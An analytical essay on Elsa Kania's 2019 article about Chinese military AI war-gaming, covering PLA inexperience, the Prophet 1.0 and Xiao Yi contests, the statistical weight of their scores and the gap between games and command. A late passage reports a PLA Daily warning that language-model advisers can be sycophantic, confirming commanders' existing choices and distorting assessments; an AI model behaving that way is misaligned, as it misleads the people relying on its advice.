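# Elsa Kania's "Learning Without Fighting" (2019) on AI war-gaming in China's military

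## The article and its background

*Learning Without Fighting: New Developments in PLA Artificial Intelligence War-Gaming* is a short article by Elsa Kania about artificial intelligence (AI) in Chinese military war games. China Brief, a periodical on Chinese politics and security from the Jamestown Foundation in Washington, published it on 9 April 2019. PLA stands for the People's Liberation Army, the armed forces of the Chinese Communist Party. Kania mainly argues that the PLA, which last fought a war in 1979, is using war games played by and against AI programs to make up for some of the combat experience it lacks. The games train officers and help the PLA work out what future wars will look like.

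In 2019, Kania was an adjunct senior fellow at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and a doctoral student in Harvard's Department of Government. The article is only about 1,500 words long, and she wrote it for readers who already follow the PLA.

### Forty years without a war

China last went to war in 1979, when it briefly invaded northern Vietnam. Jones, Heginbotham and Byman (2026), in *Peace Disease*, a report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, judge that the PLA "performed relatively poorly" in that war. Its operations abroad since then have been missions such as peacekeeping and anti-piracy patrols, which Kania thought had limited relevance to a war against a strong opponent. When she wrote, several members of the Central Military Commission, the party body that commands the PLA, were veterans of the 1979 war, but younger officers had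 no experience of war.

The PLA fears that years without a war have given it "peace disease" (*heping bing*). *The Chinese Military Speaks to Itself, Revealing Doubts* (Blasko, 2019) describes how soldiers who never expect to fight take shortcuts, pick up bad habits and go through the motions in training. Blasko, a former US Army attaché in Beijing, uses figures from the Harvard political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston, who traced the phrase back to the late 1980s. Johnston found that it and two closely related terms appeared roughly 565 times in the PLA Daily, the military's newspaper, between 2012 and mid-2018. Chan's *China’s army infiltrated by ‘peace disease’ after years without a war* reported a PLA Daily editorial that said the disease had reached every corner of the force. By then the Central Military Commission was sending inspectors to watch drills, because some officers had been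 falsifying training data.

Another of the PLA's criticisms of itself is more directly relevant to war games. From 2015, its media repeated a slogan, the "Five Incapables", according to which some officers cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy troops or cope with the unexpected. War games make players practise roughly these skills.

It is unclear how much weight this self-criticism deserves. Blasko thinks it is sincere, since most of it is in Chinese and meant for an internal audience, and he rejects the idea that it is a trick to hide growing strength. But he also calls it subjective, and notes that the PLA uses the slogans to justify particular exercises and courses. A count of newspaper articles is therefore better evidence of how much the leadership worries than of how badly the troops would fight. The worry has lasted. Ma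 (2026), in *China's military suffers from 'peace disease' despite massive spending on weapons*, cites from the report by Jones and colleagues a Chinese scholar's complaint that training lacks the "smell of gunpowder", and Chinese studies that dismiss heavily scripted pilot training as "nanny-style".

### War games and blue forces

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), in *Defense Analysis* (2023), defines war games as representations of conflict in which players make decisions and respond to the consequences. Some are played with counters on a map, others on a computer. Unlike a field exercise, a war game does not move real troops or equipment. It also differs from a simulation that a computer runs from start to finish without players, usually to produce numbers. The two are often used together, and the UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) explains that a simulation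 may determine the outcomes in a war game but is not the game itself. A war game is a game because the players' decisions change what happens next.

This definition doesn't quite fit some of the Chinese AI contests, in which one program plays another. American joint doctrine, which the GAO follows, has people making the decisions in a war game, so on a strict reading these matches are closer to simulations. They can still be useful, but they don't give anyone practice at command.

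The UK Ministry of Defence also distinguishes training games, which give commanders experience in making decisions, from analytical games, which inform a decision they actually face. The distinction isn't rigid, but its handbook quotes Francis McHugh of the US Naval War College, who wrote in 1966 that in practice a game works better when its designers aim it at one of these purposes. Kania attributes both purposes to the PLA's AI games.

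In PLA exercises, the blue force plays the enemy, as a "red team" does in American ones. The US Army's Transformation and Training Command (T2COM) explains in *China Expanding Joint Forces Training Centers and OPFOR* (2026) that the PLA keeps red for itself because it descends from the Red Army. The PLA has used blue forces in some form since 1975 and set up new dedicated units in 2014. The best known trains at Zhurihe in Inner Mongolia and is modeled on a US combined arms brigade. T2COM rates recent Chinese training more favorably than Jones and colleagues do, and reports that the air force is moving from scripted scenarios to free air combat against several blue forces.

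In field exercises, real units play the enemy, or "blue force", while in a war game staff officers or software do. If the opponent follows a script or makes the same mistake every time, officers learn only how to beat that opponent. Kania suggests that using AI to make the blue force more intelligent could make war games more realistic, and so more valuable for training and for judging how the PLA compares with a powerful adversary.

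### Computer war-gaming in the PLA before 2017

War-gaming had a poor start in the People's Republic. Mao Zedong distrusted professional officers, and many military schools closed during the Cultural Revolution of 1966–1976. The defence publisher Janes (2021) states that war games disappeared in those years, though according to a US Naval War College study it also cites, China was using American computer war games as early as 1975. In *The People’s Liberation Army on Wargaming* (War on the Rocks, 2015), which Kania cites, Dean Cheng of the Heritage Foundation finds it unclear how much war-gaming went on under Mao, if any. In 1979 China set up its first research structure for operational planning analysis, which applied methods from industry to military problems.

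Kania dates the PLA's first attempts to use expert systems, an older kind of AI, in military operations research to the late 1980s and 1990s, citing a 1994 US defence intelligence study. Expert systems apply rules written by specialists and don't learn from play, which the programs of 2017 and after could do.

The PLA's computer war games of the 1990s were unpopular. Military colleges and regional headquarters built their own with little coordination, and programmers and officers worked badly together. War on the Rocks quotes a PLA assessment of the results that "leaders don't trust it" and that units did not want to use it either. Earlier games, both on paper and on computers, had also tended to be scripted or decided by an umpire's opinion.

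Hu Xiaofeng, later a major general, changed this. He had studied systems engineering in a department under Qian Xuesen, whom China regards as the father of its nuclear and space programmes. In 1997 he moved to the PLA's National Defense University, reportedly on the orders of the Central Military Commission, to take charge of computer war-gaming. Two years later the PLA merged its scattered war-gaming laboratories into one structure, with Hu as chief designer. His team produced a series of command-training models called "Whetstone" in the early 2000s, and then "Absolute Victory", a strategic game that included economics and politics. In 2007 he began work on a system to link the strategic and campaign levels.

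Zhao (2014), in *Award-winning war game computer system creates 'realistic battlefield'*, gives the fullest description of that system. Nearly 1,000 researchers from 30 institutes contributed. One group spent two and a half months running some 3,000 computer experiments to determine the destructive force of a single weapon. In November 2010, 500 officers at the university tested a trial version in an 11-day war game, and by mid-2014 nearly 10,000 officers had taken part in simulated exercises. Hu told his younger colleagues that a mistake in building a plane loses one aircraft, while a mistake in the war-gaming system could mislead a commander into losing ten, or a whole battle. This account comes from China Daily, a state newspaper, and relies largely on Hu, so the praise needs discounting. The dates are probably right, and Kania gives a similar chronology in *Learning without Fighting*,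 a set of slides from September 2019 with almost the same title as the article.

The new games were meant to train judgement under pressure. Players had more freedom to act, worked with incomplete information and had to decide quickly. When one game produced heavy casualties, the players could examine the algorithms to see why. By 2013, according to Chinese press reports summarised in War on the Rocks, the games had spread from the strategic level to the tactical level within single services. The PLA therefore had an established computer war-gaming programme, led by an influential general, before the AI contests began.

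### AlphaGo

AlphaGo is a program for the board game Go, built by DeepMind, a London-based subsidiary of Google's parent company, Alphabet. It beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol in March 2016 and the world's top-ranked player, Ke Jie of China, in May 2017. *AlphaGo and Beyond* (Kania, 2017) explains that the program used "policy" networks to choose moves and "value" networks to evaluate positions, both trained first on games between human experts and then on games that AlphaGo played against itself.

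The PLA usually learns from other countries' wars, but Kania observes that in this case it was drawing lessons from the game of Go. AlphaGo appealed to the PLA partly because it did more than calculate faster. Ke Jie said some of its moves "would never happen in a human to human match", which suggested to strategists that a machine could invent tactics as well as execute them. PLA writers also saw Go as a fair stand-in for command, since a player has to read a complex position and plan against an opponent who is doing the same. They reasoned that if a program could surpass the best humans at Go, it might one day help to make decisions in war, or make them better than a person could.

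There is some evidence for this enthusiasm, but it is fairly thin. In the notes to The Strategy Bridge's *数字化* ("Digitalization"), also from June 2017, Kania lists a workshop on what the Lee Sedol match meant for military command. The journal China Military Science published a summary of the workshop within weeks. She also cites a lecture on making command systems more intelligent that Hu, the head of PLA war-gaming, gave in July 2016, soon after the match. In it he analysed Deep Green, an American project to predict the results of a commander's options during a battle. The workshop and lecture don't establish that AlphaGo caused the contests that followed, and in 2019 Kania claimed only that it "appears to have served as an inspiration of sorts".

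### The argument of the article

The China Brief article opens with the PLA's inexperience, its rigid command structure and its trouble with joint operations, which combine several services. Kania then describes how the PLA is responding with more realistic training, some virtual reality and more war-gaming. She connects this to "intelligentization" (*zhinenghua*), the PLA's term for building AI into its forces and for the stage of warfare it expects AI to bring. A government AI plan listed war-gaming among the technology's military uses in July 2017, and Xi Jinping called for faster progress towards intelligentization that October. The middle of the article covers the expert systems, Hu's work, the smarter blue force and AlphaGo, and then the contests of 2017 and 2018, in which programs such as Prophet 1.0 played against human teams and later against each other. Kania thinks these programs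 may contribute to decision support, software that helps commanders but leaves the decision to them. She warns that moving from games to the battlefield will be hard because real combat is much more complex.

Kania concludes that the PLA seems to be doing more AI war-gaming than the United States, and that these games could become a leading influence on the PLA's new ideas about war. She closes by asking what lessons the PLA will learn from the games, and whether it could develop its own theories of victory for intelligentized war. She also asks whether it might overestimate how far the lessons apply to real fighting, and whether the uncertainties of this new kind of warfare could make either side more likely to misjudge the military balance. She writes that the PLA is still at the stage of "speculation and experimentation" and has not yet reached full implementation.

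Most of what Kania reports is a matter of record: Xi's speech, the wording of the AI plan, who held each contest, and the scores announced by the organisers or the Chinese press. She infers the purpose and effect of the contests. Her claim that they will improve PLA officers, or supply data for better decision software, is a forecast. She gives no source for her comparison with the United States, and it is unclear whether she means AI war-gaming or war-gaming in general. If she means war-gaming in general, the comparison is doubtful, since the GAO found American forces using war games widely after a revival that began in 2015.

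Kania's wording mostly separates inference from reported fact. In the main text, she uses "could" 13 times and "appears" four times, along with "seemingly", "evidently" and several uses of "apparent". Most of these words qualify claims about what the PLA intends or what the games might achieve, though a few concern the PLA's weaknesses. In the article's last sentence, she writes only that AI war-gaming "could prove" to have a large role in future Chinese military thought.

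## The contests between people and AI programs

Kania's evidence comes from four contests between September 2017 and December 2018. She gives scores for three matches, and a program beat its human opponents in all three.

The first match was part of a forum at the National Defense University's Joint Operations Academy in September 2017. The China Institute of Command and Control (CICC), the society that hosts the country's national war-gaming competition, helped sponsor the forum. Prophet 1.0, a program developed by the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, played human teams without human help and won seven games to one. That December, it beat what China Brief describes as "top teams" three to one.

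In April 2018 the China Academy of Launch Vehicle Technology, which develops rockets, held a contest called "Decisive Victory". An "AI commander program" named Xiao Yi reportedly beat players from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Tsinghua University six games to two. The fourth contest, "Prophet – Battle Sage", ran from September to December 2018. Universities, research institutes and technology companies entered programs that played against people and against each other. Kania reports no score and describes the contest as an open test meant to improve both the programs and the human players.

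All three scores come from Kania, who took the Prophet results from the Chinese press and the Xiao Yi result from the academy that organised the contest. In *A Study of the Transformation in PLA Wargaming*, 張 (2026), a retired Taiwanese colonel, adds that the 2017 human-machine match was called "Sai Zhuge", after the ancient strategist Zhuge Liang, and that the losers were a combined team of senior staff officers. A win over senior officers would be more impressive, but Kania mentions only "human teams". Some of the colonel's other claims have weak support. For example, he relies on an online commentary for his claim that another Chinese program was part of the PLA's 2024 exercises around Taiwan.

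### How a war-game program plays

*Intelligent Decision Making Technology and Challenge of Wargame* (Yin, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), a survey from the Institute of Automation, explains how such programs work. A typical game has a red side, a blue side and a map of hexagonal cells that differ in height, terrain and cover. Each side has units, such as tanks and infantry, and a task, often to seize and hold certain cells. The program receives the positions of its own units and of any enemy units they can see. It then orders its units to move or shoot, the computer works out the results, and the cycle repeats.

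The software calculates the strength of each attack, adjusts it for circumstances and looks up the result in a table. Simulated dice rolls change the outcome, so the same shot may destroy an enemy squad, pin it down or do nothing.

Go is much simpler in these respects. Both players see the whole board, a surrounded stone always comes off, and a player makes about 150 decisions in a game. A war game involves thousands of decisions, many of them based on guesses about where the enemy is. Units have to cooperate even though their actions take different lengths of time. A destroyed unit never returns, and among expert players losing one often means losing the game. Hsieh (2021) adds in *From Chess to Warfighting*, a paper from a Taiwanese defence institute, that designers must keep changing a war game's rules as weapons and tactics change, which makes it harder for a program to build on what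 it has learned.

Self-play, in which a program improves by playing against itself as AlphaGo did, is also harder to use in war games. Plan A may beat plan B, and B may beat C, while C beats A, as in rock-paper-scissors. A program can therefore keep defeating its previous version without getting better overall. The sides are also usually unequal. In some scenarios, red has weaker forces but better reconnaissance, while blue has more tanks. Standard self-play trains both sides in the same way, which may leave the program poor at playing the weaker side. Yin and colleagues knew of no published work that had solved the problems of unequal sides and chance in war games.

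Programmers can avoid much of this difficulty by asking strong players what they would do in various situations and turning the answers into rules. According to the survey that Yin and colleagues finished in 2021, the great majority of Chinese war-game programs worked this way at the time. Rule-based programs are fairly simple to build and their decisions are easy to explain, and some had reached the level of expert players in particular scenarios. But human knowledge limits how well they play, and they adapt badly to unfamiliar situations.

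Other programs learn from records of human games, from self-play or from both. In self-play, the program plays against itself and adjusts its neural network towards the decisions that led to wins. This may produce tactics that nobody taught it, but it takes a huge number of games. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, used 50,400 ordinary processors as well as specialised chips. Some developers combine hand-written rules with learning. The rules position the units at the start, when there is little feedback to learn from, and a trained network takes over once the fighting begins.

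Kania does not say which method Prophet 1.0 used, nor is it given in the Institute's survey. Hand-written rules are the likeliest guess, because most programs used them. Hsieh describes Prophet as the AI for Mozi, a game of joint operations, but that probably refers to a later version, since the national competition did not use a game of this family until 2019. The method matters for Kania's comparison with AlphaGo. If Prophet 1.0 followed hand-written rules, its wins show that programmers had captured good human tactics and that a computer could apply them reliably, not that a machine had invented tactics of its own.

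### How much the scores prove

If Prophet 1.0 had been exactly as good as its opponents, each game would have been a coin toss, and the eight games could have turned out in 256 equally likely ways. Eight of these give seven wins and one loss, because the loss can come in any of the eight games, and one gives eight wins. The probability of winning at least seven games, as Prophet did, is therefore 9/256, or about 3.5%. The same calculation gives less striking results for the other matches.

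| Match | Score | Chance that an equal player does at least this well | Long-run win rates compatible with the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prophet 1.0, September 2017 | 7–1 | 9/256 (3.5%) | 47% to 99.7% |
| Prophet 1.0, December 2017 | 3–1 | 5/16 (31%) | 19% to 99% |
| Xiao Yi, April 2018 | 6–2 | 37/256 (14%) | 35% to 97% |

The last column gives 95% confidence intervals, which are very wide because the matches were short. Only the first result is hard to explain by luck. Prophet won ten of twelve games across its two matches, and an equally matched player would win at least that many about 1.9% of the time. Prophet was therefore fairly likely to be better than the teams it played, but it could have been anywhere from slightly to overwhelmingly better.

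These figures are valid only if the games were independent and equally hard, and they may not have been. If Prophet had the stronger side more often, its score overstates its skill. If the human players worked out how it played as the match went on, the later games were harder for it than the earlier ones. The reported scores may also be selective, since organisers have more reason to publicise a win than a loss. If they had held ten eight-game matches between equal opponents, there would be a 30% chance that the program won at least one of them by 7–1 or better. There is no evidence that they did this, but the three favourable scores in the press would be stronger evidence if they came from a complete list of results.

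Even the score from a hundred games would leave the most important questions open: how good the opponents were, whether the rules were realistic, and whether the program would have coped with a new map or a different mix of forces. Xiao Yi's opponents came from a research academy and a university, and there is no sign that any of them had commanded troops. Yin and colleagues found little research on how war-game programs handle surprises such as a destroyed bridge, bad weather or unexpected reinforcements.

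The Institute of Automation doesn't seem to have considered Prophet's 7–1 win conclusive. Four years later, its researchers wrote in the survey that existing algorithms were still some distance from a breakthrough against human players. Their assessment is probably the best single guide to how much weight the 2017 scores deserve, because the Institute had good reason to emphasize its own success.

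### The contests after 2018

Kania reported plans to move from simple land battles to fighting at sea, in the air and in cyberspace. The national competition soon expanded into some of these areas. Its 2017 game was a tactical land battle. According to Kania's slides from September 2019, the 2018 game covered naval warfare, including the battles between the United States and Japan around Guadalcanal in 1942–43. The 2019 game, "Future Commander", simulated joint operations at sea, in the air, in space and across the electromagnetic spectrum. Kania called it "basically" a civilian version of the PLA's Mozi system. At the 2020 competition, according to 張, a program from the PLA's National University of Defense Technology defended a fleet against a massed air attack without human orders, using decoys to make the attackers waste ammunition.

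Kania returned to the contests with Ian Burns McCaslin in *Learning Warfare from the Laboratory*, a report for the Institute for the Study of War. They write that the competitions have produced increasingly powerful AI systems since 2017. This is plausible, but a program can win its year's competition simply because the other entries are weak. A better test would be to play programs from different years against each other in the same scenarios. Kania and McCaslin also describe the competitions as a form of national defence education that encourages patriotism and an interest in military affairs among thousands of students. The competitions can serve this purpose even if the programs don't improve.

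The armed services also ran AI challenges. *The PLA's AI Competitions* (2020), by Marcus Clay of the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute, surveys them, and most of those it describes had nothing to do with war games. The air force held drone contests from 2018. That year the Strategic Support Force, whose duties included military space operations, founded the Tianzhi Cup, a contest in processing satellite images and other data. In 2020 the Rocket Force held a contest in image recognition for precision strikes, and the navy showed off small underwater drones.

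A 2020 contest was much closer to a war game. The Central Military Commission's Equipment Development Department invited entrants to train programs for a joint attack on an enemy-held island, which Clay reads as a euphemism for invading Taiwan. The red side had to destroy two command posts, and both sides could use nearly a hundred types of unit, including bombers, destroyers and electronic warfare aircraft. Clay thinks the challenges matter largely because they bring young engineers and new ideas into the PLA's closed research and procurement system. If so, a contest may be worth holding even when the PLA has no use for the winning program.

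The Institute of Automation later developed AlphaWar, which learns from human examples and from self-play. Yin and colleagues report that in 2020 it passed a Turing test in games against expert players, meaning the players could not tell it was a machine. The survey doesn't give the number of participants or how often they guessed wrong. In a separate assessment, players and experts compared AlphaWar with the top-ranked human in a trial tournament, scoring both on qualities such as strategy and use of terrain. Chen reports in the South China Morning Post story *Chinese AI plays war games like a human* that AlphaWar trailed the best humans in coordinating its units and using its weapons.

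A Turing test measures how human a program seems, not how well it plays. A program that passes for human could be a good opponent for officers to train against, but there is less reason to expect it to produce the unfamiliar tactics that drew the PLA to AlphaGo. To be a convincing blue force, it would also need to fight like an American commander, which the test did not measure.

The Institute also runs MiaoSuan, a war-gaming platform where people and programs compete. Its related website offers matches between programs, between people and programs, and between mixed teams. Several programs in the Institute's survey come from military colleges, including the Information Engineering University and the People's Armed Police officers' college, so the PLA's own schools were building these systems as well as following civilian work on them.

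By December 2025 the national competition was in its ninth year. Beijing University of Chemical Technology's *Students from the College of Information Science and Technology won the National* (2025) reports that about 23,000 people took part and that the university's team won the event for people and AI working together. The winners used large AI models with added specialist knowledge in a simulated joint campaign. Prophet had set machines against people, but this event rewarded teams for combining the two. The competition also included manual war games for the first time. A few days earlier, its host, CICC, had published *Requirements for the design of an intelligent wargame system* (2025), a design standard for AI war-gaming systems.

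War games were spreading through the PLA at the same time. *从手工到智能* ("From manual to intelligent", 2025), from China's state broadcaster CCTV, called 2025 the first year of large-scale war-gaming trials across the PLA and the People's Armed Police. Twenty units and colleges demonstrated their games at a meeting in Henan province. Some of the AI was modest. Officers at the Naval Aviation University liked manual games because they were easy to learn, but calculating the results by hand took too long, so they built a version in which a computer does it. An expert from the National University of Defense Technology told CCTV that planning and command decisions must not exclude people. As a state broadcaster, CCTV had reason to make the trials look successful, and it gave no evidence that they had improved anyone's performance.

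### Training data from the contests

Kania argues that the contests produce data for training better AI systems. Chen, Shang and colleagues (2025) offer a small test of this claim in *An Interpretable Wargame Situation Prediction Method Based on Heterogeneous Graph Neural Networks*. They used records of 108 land battles that people fought against each other on MiaoSuan in 2021. They trained a model, WarGraph, to work out from a record which side had won.

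The researchers took 1,800 snapshots from each battle. For each snapshot they built a network of links recording which cells were visible from each other, which units had spotted or fired at which others, and where each unit stood. The model condensed each snapshot into a short list of numbers, then used the whole sequence to identify the winner. It also marked the moments that had most influenced its answer, which could help players review a game. Its best accuracy was 90.91%, about nine percentage points higher than that of the rival models.

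The result is less certain than the percentages suggest. The researchers trained the model on 80% of the battles and tested it on the rest, which leaves about 22. An accuracy of 90.91% is 20 right out of 22, two more than the best rivals. With so few tests, the model's true accuracy could be anywhere from about 71% to 99%. Chen and colleagues' results table also shows that WarGraph's score varied between 18 and 20 out of 22 with the training settings, so the headline figure is its best result. Five of the eight rival models had a best score of exactly 18. That could be a coincidence, but it would also happen if one side had won 18 of the test battles and those models had learned to predict that side every time.

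WarGraph's task is also easier than an AI commander's. It identifies the winner of a finished battle from a record that includes most of the fighting. It doesn't choose moves, and the study did not test whether it could help a player choose better ones.

Kania was therefore right that war-gaming platforms would yield usable data, although this example is modest. The games were between people, so they don't show how useful human-machine matches are as a source of data. There are also very few of them by the standards of game-playing AI, since AlphaGo trained on about 160,000 human games, according to Hsieh. Kania's slides mention "thousands of rounds" of matches involving programs, which would help, and self-play can generate as many more as a developer's computing budget allows. But all of these games follow the platform's own rules, so they can't supply the records of real combat that the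 PLA lacks. 張 warns that programs trained without such records may fit the simulation too closely.

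## Can an army learn war from games?

Kania doesn't set out her argument step by step, but it comes down to four premises and a conclusion.

1. The PLA's lack of combat experience is a handicap.
2. War games, especially games with AI in them, can supply part of what is missing.
3. What works in a game carries over, at least partly, to real command.
4. The PLA is doing this on a larger scale than the United States.

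Kania concludes that AI war-gaming could become a leading influence on how the PLA thinks about war. The comparison with the United States matters least to this conclusion, because the games could shape Chinese thinking even if the Americans played more of them.

### Combat experience

Kania reports that people often call the Chinese military's lack of combat experience a major liability. In her first note she refers readers to *China's Military Has No Combat Experience* (2018), by the RAND Corporation analyst Timothy Heath, for the view that experience matters only in combination with other factors. Heath compares two battles. At Kasserine Pass in Tunisia in 1943, American troops fighting their first major battle against the Germans were badly spread out, poorly disciplined and rigidly commanded, and they lost nearly 6,500 men. At Ia Drang in Vietnam in 1965, outnumbered American soldiers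 who were also new to combat held off repeated attacks by a seasoned enemy.

Two battles are too few to measure how much experience is worth, but they show that inexperienced troops don't always lose. The second example is weaker evidence than it looks, because Hal Moore, who commanded the first American battalion into Ia Drang, had fought in Korea, so his inexperienced soldiers had an experienced leader. The PLA has almost no leaders with combat experience left.

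Heath has since made a more basic criticism. In a January 2025 paper, described in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Not 10 Feet Tall*, he argues that fighting a war isn't the PLA's primary purpose. If he is right, the PLA's inexperience partly results from what the party wants its army for, and better war games would not change that.

The November 2026 report by Jones and colleagues lists the PLA's weaknesses in more detail, and war games would do little for many of them. Commanders share authority with political commissars, which could slow decisions in combat. The navy is poor at hunting submarines. The PLA has few overseas bases and limited transport for operations far from home, and corruption has produced defective weapons and falsified training certificates. Practice would probably help most with joint operations and "dynamic targeting" (quickly finding and striking unplanned targets).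 Jones and colleagues looked specifically for weaknesses, to offset studies that focus on Chinese strengths, so their list isn't a balanced estimate. They also say that China has become more competent in almost every area, and that any military, including the American one, would struggle in a major war.

The PLA has lost experience at the top since Kania wrote. *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (Lim, 2026) reports that on 24 January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations into Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of its Joint Staff Department. They were the PLA's last two top leaders with substantial operational experience. Of the six members Xi appointed to the commission in 2022, only Zhang Shengmin remained, a career discipline inspector who has never commanded troops in the field. Liu's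 post, which is central to operational planning, was empty for the first time since the Cultural Revolution.

The military lost less combat experience from this than it might seem. The National Interest's *China's Lack of Military Experience Might Cost It in a Real Fight* (2019) quotes Heath, who had expected the remaining veterans to retire within a few years. Lessons from a land war in 1979 would also be of limited use in a fight over Taiwan. The vacancy in the planning post probably does more damage than the loss of the veterans' experience in Vietnam.

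Lim thinks Xi's distrust of his commanders explains both the purges and the PLA's enthusiasm for AI, because Xi hopes machines will make up for the commanders' failings. Kania thought the PLA was using AI to compensate for weaknesses it had identified in itself. Both could be true. But Lim's evidence comes largely from the PLA Daily, an official newspaper, which is a better guide to what the PLA is willing to print than to Xi's motives.

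The Chinese military's inexperience with new weapons may matter more than its lack of veterans. China is fielding unmanned weapons quickly, and none of its officers has fought a war with them. The Star's *Can PLA training catch up with China’s rapid weapon development?* (2026) reports that officials, in a rare warning, urged commanders to improve their scientific and technical knowledge and to use their new equipment boldly.

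### What war games can supply

Kania sees three benefits in war-gaming: officers practise making decisions, the PLA discovers new ways to fight, and the games produce data for decision-support software. The evidence for these benefits varies widely.

Practice is the best-supported use of war games, and the evidence long predates AI. In *Too Much Tech Can Ruin Wargames* (2025), Compton, Mroszczyk and Tattar of the US Naval War College describe the games their college ran between the world wars with little more than model ships on a floor. Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, later said these games had prepared the navy for everything in the war with Japan except the kamikaze attacks. He said this in a lecture at the college, so he was probably being somewhat polite. Still, the precedent helps Kania's case, because the US Navy of 1941 had not fought a major fleet battle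 since 1898.

The Chinese state describes its own games in much the same way. In a television report on the 2025 trials across the PLA, carried by Huanqiu, the Chinese-language site of the Global Times, the state broadcaster said that war games let commanders learn to fight without fighting a war, which is close to Kania's title. Kania had inferred this purpose six years earlier from a handful of contests.

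The same report mentions dozens of games on display, built on the principle of "one battle, one game". Designers follow a common standard but write detailed rules for each battle. This should make a game more useful for rehearsing that battle, but it may also prepare officers mainly for a war that goes as the designers expected.

A simulation can be realistic in its details and still feel like a game. Zhang, Li and Mao (2026) visited a Rocket Force brigade for the PLA Daily article *用好AI为战斗力赋能，“虚拟战场”越来越接近实战* ("Using AI well to strengthen combat power, the 'virtual battlefield' comes ever closer to real combat"). Soldiers there had often felt that simulated training was like a video game, without the tension of a battlefield where mistakes have serious consequences. The brigade's upgraded system copies the positions of real troops and equipment into a simulation, where an AI blue force attacks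 them with digital weapons. In the drill the reporters watched, an unidentified aircraft approached the brigade's position, the crew tried to jam it, and the umpires announced that the jamming had failed. The system also records which crews reacted slowly, whereas instructors used to judge performance partly by impression.

The brigade's leaders say the opponent now feels as if it is right in front of them. The article gives no results from before and after the upgrade, and PLA Daily stories about training often describe an old problem to praise the solution. Even so, the complaint about video games has merit, because software can surprise an officer but can't make him afraid of dying.

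There is less reason to think that AI games will reveal new ways to fight. Compton and colleagues stress that war games don't predict the results of wars. They are useful for showing how people respond when a plan fails. But they can miss new tactics, as when hundreds of players over two decades never thought of kamikaze attacks. A program can try far more moves than people can, but only moves that the rules allow.

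The programs have had limits of their own. In *Construction Approach of LLM-empowered Tactical Wargame*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe conventional war-game programs as inflexible, simplistic in their strategies and expensive to build. They propose combining those programs with large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. This gives them an interest in stressing the faults of older methods, but the Institute of Automation's researchers had reported similar problems. These faults may not last long. A list of recent stories in the newsletter Wargaming Weekly, *Are we ready for AI-powered wargaming?* (2026), includes an AI program that beat top rivals in a war game with fewer practice games, though a better player would still be limited to the designers' idea of war.

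The PLA wants to buy the kind of software that Kania expected the games to help build. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, in *China's Military AI Wish List* (2026), examined thousands of the PLA's public requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024 and found that some were for AI decision-support systems. These requests aren't evidence that war-game records are useful for building such systems.

### From the game to command

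Kania expected this step to be hard. Hu Xiaofeng, the PLA's chief war-game designer, evidently took the problem seriously too. In 2020, Hu and Qi Dawei published a paper on the gap between games and command.

According to CNA's *The China AI and Autonomy Report* (2022), a newsletter from an American research organisation, contributors to the PLA Daily criticised the way developers were testing AI command systems in April 2022. They complained that the tests borrowed too much from gaming and put too much weight on scores and win rates. They wanted to know whether a system could do a commander's work, such as recognising a change in the situation and predicting what would come next, fitting a plan to the objective, coping with a major change during the operation, and sending timely and complete orders to every unit. They also wanted military experts on the evaluation teams alongside the technical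 ones.

By these standards, Prophet's win over human teams shows very little. A program can win by shooting accurately and never tiring, yet be unable to explain its plan to a subordinate. Taiwanese analysts have a related worry about War Skull, a Chinese war-gaming system whose second version came out in 2020. It combines modular strategies to suit different opponents, but Defense One (2025) reports that its value in real combat remains uncertain, partly because such systems can behave unpredictably in complex scenarios.

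Two later projects look like steps from playing war games towards commanding forces. The first is a "virtual commander" that became public in 2024. Chen reports in *Chinese scientists create and cage world's first AI commander* that a team led by senior engineer Jia Chenxing built it at the National Defense University's joint operations college in Shijiazhuang. It imitates human commanders, including their experience, personality and flaws, and has supreme command in large computer war games that involve every branch of the PLA. The researchers confine it to the laboratory because only the party's Central Military Commission may mobilise the armed forces.

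The virtual commander was built partly because too few human commanders are available to take part in simulations, according to EurAsian Times' *China Unveils World's 1st Virtual Military Commander*. Letting simulations run without them is useful, but it doesn't bring AI much closer to commanding real forces. Because the program copies human commanders, it also inherits their lack of combat experience. If officers have wrong ideas about how a landing on Taiwan would go, a faithful imitation of them will repeat those ideas.

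The other project, a staff assistant for battalion commanders, is closer to real use. CW Pakistan's *China Deploys Battlefield AI Command System That Outperforms Human Commanders* (2026) summarises a paper that Bo Huang of the National University of Defense Technology and colleagues published on 12 March 2026. The assistant uses large language models to sort incoming battlefield reports, pick out the most urgent dangers and point out what the commander still doesn't know. The researchers have built it into a command information platform and tested it in a simulated beach landing against five military experts, who had served an average of 12 years and had researched amphibious warfare.

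The AI assistant reportedly made decisions 43% faster and recalled important information with over 90% accuracy despite electronic jamming, but neither figure is clear. CW Pakistan writes that the command team acted 43% faster "than before", which suggests a comparison between the team with and without the assistant. The Defense Post's *China Says AI Outperformed Human Commanders With 90% Accuracy in Simulation* instead reports that the AI decided 43% faster than experienced commanders, which would be a different experiment. "43% faster" is also ambiguous. A decision that used to take ten minutes might now take seven, if the team works at 1.43 times its old speed, or a little under six, if the time falls by 43%.

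The accuracy figure has a similar problem. If it means that the assistant found over 90% of the important reports, we also need to know how many unimportant ones it passed on, because a program that forwarded everything would score 100% and be useless. Neither number measures whether the commander made better decisions. The test used only five experts and one scenario, so it supports only the modest claim that the assistant can help a staff handle information quickly in a simulation. CW Pakistan's headline claim that the assistant "outperforms human commanders" goes well beyond that.

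Unlike Prophet, which could only win or lose a game, a language model that advises a commander may give him the answers he wants. In June 2026 the PLA Daily called this tendency, known as sycophancy, a "severe threat" and blamed the way developers train models on human feedback, as Liu (2026) reports in *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield*. The newspaper warned that a flattering model could distort its assessments, ignore alternatives and confirm a choice the commander had already made, and it named war-gaming as one of the activities at risk. The warning is hard to reconcile with the hope that AI will correct officers' weaknesses, because a commander with poor judgement has the greatest need for an assistant that disagrees with him.

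### The comparison with the United States

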